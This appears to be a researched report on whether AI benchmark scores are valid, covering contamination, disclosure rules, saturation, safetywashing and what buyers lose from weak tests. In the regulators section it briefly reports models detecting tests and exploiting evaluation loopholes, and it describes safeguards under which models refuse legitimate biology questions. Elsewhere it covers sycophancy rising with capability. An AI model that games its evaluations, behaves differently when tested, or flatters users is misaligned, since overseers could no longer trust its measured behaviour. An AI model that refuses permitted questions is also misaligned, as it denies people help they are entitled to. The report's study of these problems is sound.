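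Godey and colleagues believe that current conditions favour contamination, because detection is unreliable and developers value a lead on well-known benchmarks more than better writing. This is a judgement, as they did not estimate the values in the formula from data. Their experiments also suggest the benefit of contamination has limits. Even when test data made up as much as 75% of a late training mixture, their models became competitive with other open models but did not pull far ahead of them.

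Developers can also contaminate their data accidentally. Most use automatic filters to select good web pages for training. Godey and colleagues hid 35 benchmark questions among almost 100,000 web documents and ranked everything with four such filters. One filter, the DCLM classifier, placed every hidden question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. Keeping only the top 5% of pages would make such leaked questions about 20 times as common in the training data. A developer that chose its filter by comparing benchmark scores might therefore pick the one that lets in the most leaked questions.

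### Open items or secret ones

One proposed remedy is to publish the result for every item instead of only the total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* supports this proposal with OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models. The archive revealed a flaw in a test of simple deduction, in which models work out which animal a character fears. The items fell into three groups that closely matched the correct answers, such as "sheep" or "wolf". Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, a problem nobody could have seen from the totals.

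Releasing models' answers to individual test items is one of the cheapest reforms because evaluators already have the answers and don't need to run the models again, although someone still has to convert and check the files. It also lets outsiders do validity work that the developer has little incentive to pay for.

However, publishing the items themselves makes it easier for developers to train on them. *GardenBench* describes the dilemma in legal benchmarks, where makers tend either to publish everything and risk contamination, or to report selected findings that outsiders can't check. Esposito and Zhang represent the trade-off with a formula for how validity changes from one year to the next:

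next year's B = (1 − loss rate) × this year's B + renewal

In the long run, B settles at renewal divided by the loss rate. If renewal adds 20 units a year and public items lose 40% of their value annually, B settles at 50. If keeping the items secret cuts the loss to 20%, B doubles to 100. But if nobody can see what the maker is doing and it lets renewal fall to 10, B drops back to 50, the same level as with public items.

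Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend keeping current items secret while publishing how the benchmark works, including who governs it, how experts write the items, how the maker checks for contamination and when it retires old items. Wohnig and colleagues propose a more detailed version called PeerBench. Models would take secret tests in a sealed environment. The organisers would replace a fixed share of the items each round and could publish the old ones. Contributors would first register a hash of each test so outsiders could later check that nobody had altered it.

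Delayed release still leaves a period in which people rely on scores they can't check, so buyers may learn of faulty items only after choosing a model. Sealed testing is also difficult with commercial models, because either the developer has to hand over its model or the evaluator has to send the secret items to the developer's servers.

The conflict is greatest for scores that have to convince the public. A retailer choosing a model for its own use can keep its test cases secret indefinitely and have its own staff check them. It can also publish scores for each type of case without publishing any customer's message.

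### Outside evaluators and complete lists of tests

Independent evaluators have less reason than a developer to prefer a flattering result, but they often depend on the developer for access and sometimes for money. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) examines having outside assessors work inside an AI company, as METR has done in pilot projects. The public might be told nothing about a review, only that it took place, or what it found, either in summary or in detail. Under one option, the company could block publication of the findings but would have to disclose the purpose and dates of the work.

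Even this seemingly weak safeguard would restore part of the unraveling argument. If buyers know that assessors spent a month testing a model on customer service, they can ask why the company blocked the report. The company's silence would still be ambiguous, since it might have blocked the report to protect trade secrets rather than to hide poor results.

A stronger rule would require companies to disclose every test they ran. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) analyses an intermediate rule, under which the party reporting results can leave out only the experiments after a certain point. For example, a company could hide its thirteenth test and all later ones if it reported the first 12. This would prevent it from selecting only the successful tests, although it could still stop reporting when the results so far looked favourable.

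A company that must publish every test result may decide to run fewer tests. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models an agent who tests a product's safety for a decision maker with higher standards, and finds conditions under which hidden testing leaves both of them better off. A sensible rule might therefore require AI companies to publish the evaluations they intend to use in a launch but let them keep exploratory tests private. The rule would have to define the difference carefully, or companies would label every test exploratory until they had seen the score.

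Leaderboards could start encouraging disclosure without waiting for a law or an agreement among developers. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) suggests that they accept a standard form with each score and show readers which details the developer has disclosed. The paper acknowledges that a bad experiment can still have a perfect form, for instance if it used the wrong benchmark for the question. But a developer that left a field empty when a rival had completed it would at least have a competitive reason to fill it in.

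### Public money, law and purchasing

Public funding most directly addresses the gap in Esposito and Zhang's model, because a government can count the benefits to everyone. In the expert-checking example, a subsidy of £74,000 would cover the producer's shortfall on the second and third rounds, which are worth £280,000 to society. Esposito and Zhang propose public evaluation institutes similar to the US standards agency NIST, with legal protection from the companies whose models they test.

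A public institute would be more useful if it funded work that many buyers could share, such as studies comparing test scores with results in use or methods for checking LLM judges, because it could not build a refund test for every shop. Even with public funding, it could choose poorly and keep paying for well-known general benchmarks because their results attract attention.

Esposito and Zhang also want companies that use benchmarks to prove legal compliance to disclose who designed the hardest items, whether anyone has checked for contamination, and when the benchmark last changed. Existing rules are less specific. In the United States, NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary. In it, NIST asks organisations to demonstrate that their systems are valid and reliable and to document how far the results generalise.

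The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks to evaluate them using standardised, up-to-date methods. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (The Next Web, August 2026). The evaluation duties concern dangers such as large-scale accidents or misuse, and do not require developers to show that a leaderboard score predicts how well a model performs a particular task, such as handling refunds.

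Buyers could ask for that evidence themselves. A government department or a large retailer could refuse to consider a model unless the developer listed every relevant test it had run and let the buyer test the model on cases hidden from the developer. Small shops lack that bargaining power, but a trade association could run one trial for all its members. It could score routine, disputed and fraudulent requests separately so that each shop could apply its own weights. Members could afford the trial by sharing its cost, and developers would have a reason to take part, since a good result would reach many customers.

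## What is lost when validity gets little attention

A trade association's trial would cost its members money, and so would any other way of getting more validity work done. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of this work researchers already do and who is harmed when they do too little.

### How much checking researchers do

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, started with 46,114 papers that six leading conferences had published up to 2024. They kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models, then used a language model to narrow these to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those 522 and found 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

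For each paper, a reviewer recorded what quality the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its makers claimed the results showed. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Of the papers that defined the quality they measured, 47.8% used a contested definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

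The first figure is probably generous, because the reviewers accepted some fairly weak evidence, such as a benchmark maker's suggestion that a design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.52, which would mean they agreed about 68% of the time on a question with three possible answers. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at a conference, so it provides little evidence about tests such as GDPval.

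Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define the quality they want to measure, keep other skills from affecting the score, and choose items that represent the whole task. They should explain the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination, and use statistical methods to compare models. They should also analyse the errors models make and justify the claim that the benchmark measures the quality they defined.

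The advice about reused data is easy to overlook. AIME is a mathematics competition that students sit without calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Bean and colleagues also apply their list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems, but are less satisfied with treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

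### When the leading models all score the same

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks by comparing the gap between the first and fifth models with the noise in their scores. If s₁ and s₅ are those two scores and n is the number of items, then

noise = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

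saturation index = e^(−(gap / noise)²)

The index runs from 0 to 1. Akhtar and colleagues count 0.7 or more as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached that level.

That count depends heavily on the √n in the formula. An ordinary standard error would use n, but the researchers used √n to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on a test with 10,000 items. The formula treats the test as if it had 100 items and gives an index of 0.82. With the actual number of items, the index would be practically zero. When the researchers switched to n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although their order hardly changed.

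The formula also affects two of the paper's conclusions about test design. Akhtar and colleagues report that larger tests are less saturated, but the formula gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores. They also found no clear difference from keeping test items private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, though the simple trend was not statistically significant.

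When scores plateau, nobody can tell without validity evidence whether to stop working on the task or replace the test. If every leading model scores near 100% on a valid test of refund decisions, this saturation probably means the models have mastered the task, and the retailer can choose the cheapest. But 40 of the 60 benchmarks had documented problems, such as contamination, wrong answers or ambiguous questions. Models can also cluster at a low score because the test marks correct work as wrong.

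### Buyers and the people they serve

Buyers who pick the wrong model seldom find out, because they don't see how the rejected one would have done. In the clearest documented case of an unsupported claim to buyers, vendors advertised legal research software as free of hallucinations. Testing proved the claim false but did not measure how much any law firm lost by buying the products.

Rankings can also change after a purchase. In October 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro entered Artificial Analysis's general index in fourth place. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model lost that position the following week, when Artificial Analysis updated the index. A rule such as "buy one of the top four" could therefore have given two answers within two weeks. Either version of the index might have been the better guide, so the change doesn't prove that anyone bought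 the wrong model.

Tests close to a buyer's own work can be retired just as quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists τ²-Bench Telecom and τ³-Banking, in which agents serve simulated customers, as legacy evaluations, alongside GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. A retailer that had used either customer-service test in place of its own would need a replacement.

The people who suffer most from an error often had no part in choosing the system. For example, hospitals adopted software that missed 67% of sepsis cases, and those patients went without alerts. It is unknown how many of them would have recovered faster with an alert. Another healthcare system enrolled too few Black patients because it selected people by cost. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed this error.

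A model that decides refunds could create the same split. If it wrongly refuses a £40 refund, the customer loses £40 and the shop keeps it. The shop loses money only if the customer complains or stops buying, so it has less reason to test for wrongful refusals than for wrongful payments. Customers who give up without complaining would bear most of the cost.

### Regulators

Governments mostly want to know about rare or future dangers, which they can only measure through proxies. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Meanwhile, a few jurisdictions are turning some voluntary safety practices into legal requirements. The concern is about what could happen, and is not based on a recorded case of a regulator approving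 a dangerous model because of a bad test.

Weak proxies can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models later found no significant benefit to beginners, but it was too small to rule out a modest one, so it can't establish that the safeguards were unnecessary. If a larger trial had found no benefit, the harm from the weak proxy would have been that models refused to answer legitimate biology questions.

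### Researchers who improve the wrong thing

Benchmark results influence which research gets funded. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the most advanced AI did no better than simple statistical methods on a speech benchmark that the US defence research agency DARPA ran in 1987. The result contributed to a long decline in interest and funding. In 2012, a neural network's success on ImageNet helped reverse that decline.

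When a score has a lot of influence, researchers can spend years raising it without improving the ability they care about. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that "hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing is the field's term for raising a score step by step.

Wang and Heckel (2026) provide a possible example in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. They compared a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters with versions that other researchers had trained further to improve its reasoning. The published scores of those versions averaged 27 points higher than the original's.

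Wang and Heckel then briefly trained all the models, including the original, for the test. Each model first practised on a single problem with a known answer. It then attempted the benchmark's questions many times, and the training rewarded whichever answer it gave most often, without using the answer key. Afterwards, the average gap almost disappeared. Wang and Heckel conclude that many of the reported gains came from familiarity with the type of task rather than better reasoning.

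Another explanation is that the short course taught the original model some of the reasoning that the others had learned from longer training. In that case the gains were real but took more training than necessary. Users of the models as released would benefit from the improved versions under either explanation. One improved version, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, also stayed ahead after the course, so at least some of the further training had taught more than familiarity.

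Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found a similar effect in research on emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. When they gave every model the same training for the task, most of the sudden jumps vanished. Scientists who tried to explain those jumps may therefore have been studying differences in how models were trained for the task.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

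In 2024, Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety. They examined safety scores on which higher always means safer. Some of these scores rose closely with general ability, while others fell as it rose.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
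| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, answer in the text | Reading a passage about people from different groups | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| BBQ, answer not in the text | Not filling the gap with a stereotype | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

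A developer could raise the first three scores just by training a larger model. The last two tended to get worse as models became more capable, so a company that reported only ETHICS and TruthfulQA could show steady progress while its models became more likely to flatter users.

The choice of formula can have the same effect. Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time, while another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome (lower is better), is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores on MMLU had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

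The documented case of misuse involves BBQ, a bias benchmark. Some of its questions are answered in the text and were included as a comparison for questions the text leaves open, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind presented results on these comparison questions as a safety metric. The 2026 study of 56 benchmarks found that BBQ accuracy correlates more closely with reasoning scores than with other bias scores. Neither study shows that anyone used a biased model because of such a score, so that harm is an inference.

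A safety improvement can be real even when it correlates highly with general capability. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better informed, whatever the cause. But funding decisions can suffer, because a safety team could take credit for gains that would have happened without it while problems such as flattery get less attention. The correlations come from 2024 models and may have changed.

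### When a bad test understates ability

Most of these errors make AI look better than it is, but a test can also make a model look worse, as the coding benchmarks that rejected correct programs did. Wang and Heckel found that a medical test greatly underestimated models' ability to diagnose patients from their history, examination, laboratory results and scans. MedGemma, a small medical model, scored 69.4% at first and 86% after the short training. A smaller general model rose from 21.9%, worse than guessing, to 42.3%. Two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached about the same accuracy as doctors.

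A hospital that relied on the first scores might reject a small model that it could have trained cheaply and run on its own computers. This loss is inferred. The higher scores also have limits, because the models were trained on the same cases they were tested on, though without the diagnoses, and received all the information at once instead of having to request it. 69.4% would be the better estimate for a hospital that planned to use MedGemma without further training.

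Underestimates could matter more to a regulator. If an open-weight model does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge because the format is unfamiliar, someone who downloads it might need only a few hours of training to bring out the knowledge the test missed.

### Hardt's defence of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, accepts much of the case against benchmarks but argues that they have still served the field well. Quanta Magazine reports that he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". His book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) discusses the objections that researchers exploit flaws in test data and that results often fail to carry over to the real world. In an essay of the same name, he points out that machine learning has advanced mainly through competition for higher scores. Anyone who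 accepts that AI has really progressed must therefore accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked.

His explanation is that models keep the same ranking even when their scores change. Researchers tested this by rebuilding the test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, with the original procedures. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet* reports that accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet test, a loss equal to about five years of progress. But models have tended to rank in the same order from one image benchmark to another. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise very different. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet.

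A researcher deciding which design to develop needs to know only how the designs rank, but a company deciding whether software can sort photographs without human help needs to know the error rate, and the ImageNet score would have misled it. Hardt's evidence therefore gives good support for using benchmarks to guide research, but much weaker support for using them to decide whether a product is ready.

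Hardt also thinks the old stability has broken down for language models. One reason is that developers train them on different data, so a weaker model may be better prepared for a test. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks. Two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time when the models were tested as released, and about 88% of the time after every model had received the same training for each benchmark.

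This result is useful to a buyer who plans to train a model on its own cases, because a ranking made this way is more likely to hold for its task. It is less useful to a buyer who will use a commercial model without further training. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to the leading models of late 2026.

The second reason is that leaderboards now combine many tasks, and some ways of combining them are unstable. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank on three tasks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then two weak models join. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, which drops A from second to fourth on that task. A's average becomes 2 while B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. Averaging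 raw scores would avoid this problem.

Hardt's historical argument also lacks a comparison case. The field progressed rapidly while using benchmarks, but nobody knows whether it would have progressed faster with better ones. Hardt concedes that the success of benchmarks is an observation made in hindsight, not a scientific lesson, and he wants researchers to work out when benchmarks can be trusted.

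### Whether careful validation is worth the money

A retailer might object that models improve too fast for application-specific testing to be worthwhile. By the time it has tested two models on refunds, a better one will be available, so it could instead buy whichever model leads the general index.

Whether that is right depends on how many requests the retailer handles. Suppose two models have the same general score, but their refund accuracy varies around the expected level with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, as in the earlier shortlist example. Always picking the better model would gain an average of 0.56 × 4.7, or about 2.6 points, over choosing at random. Picking the winner of a test on 300 shared cases would gain about 2.5 points. If the retailer decides 50,000 requests a year and each mistake costs £20, the test saves £25,000 a year, or £6,250 if a new model replaces the winner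 after three months. Marking the replies takes 100 hours and costs £2,500 at £25 an hour, so the test is worth running even if the retailer never reuses the cases. A shop with 5,000 requests a year would save only £625 in three months and should probably skip the test.

Progress can also weaken the case for testing by making all the leading models good enough. If refund accuracy varied by only half a point between them, even a perfect test would save the larger retailer about £700 in three months. But the retailer would need to test the models to learn that they were this similar, and it would still have to look for rare, expensive mistakes.

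Limited money for validation could also go to the work that matters most. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that a benchmark for tracking the best models should concentrate on the most valuable fields instead of sampling the whole economy. The best model scored 12% on their test, so rapid general progress has not yet made such work easy. However, they prioritize fields where AI will earn the most, and considering the harm an error could cause can lead to different priorities. A missed case of sepsis can do far more damage than a wrong refund, whether or not hospital software is among the most profitable uses of AI.
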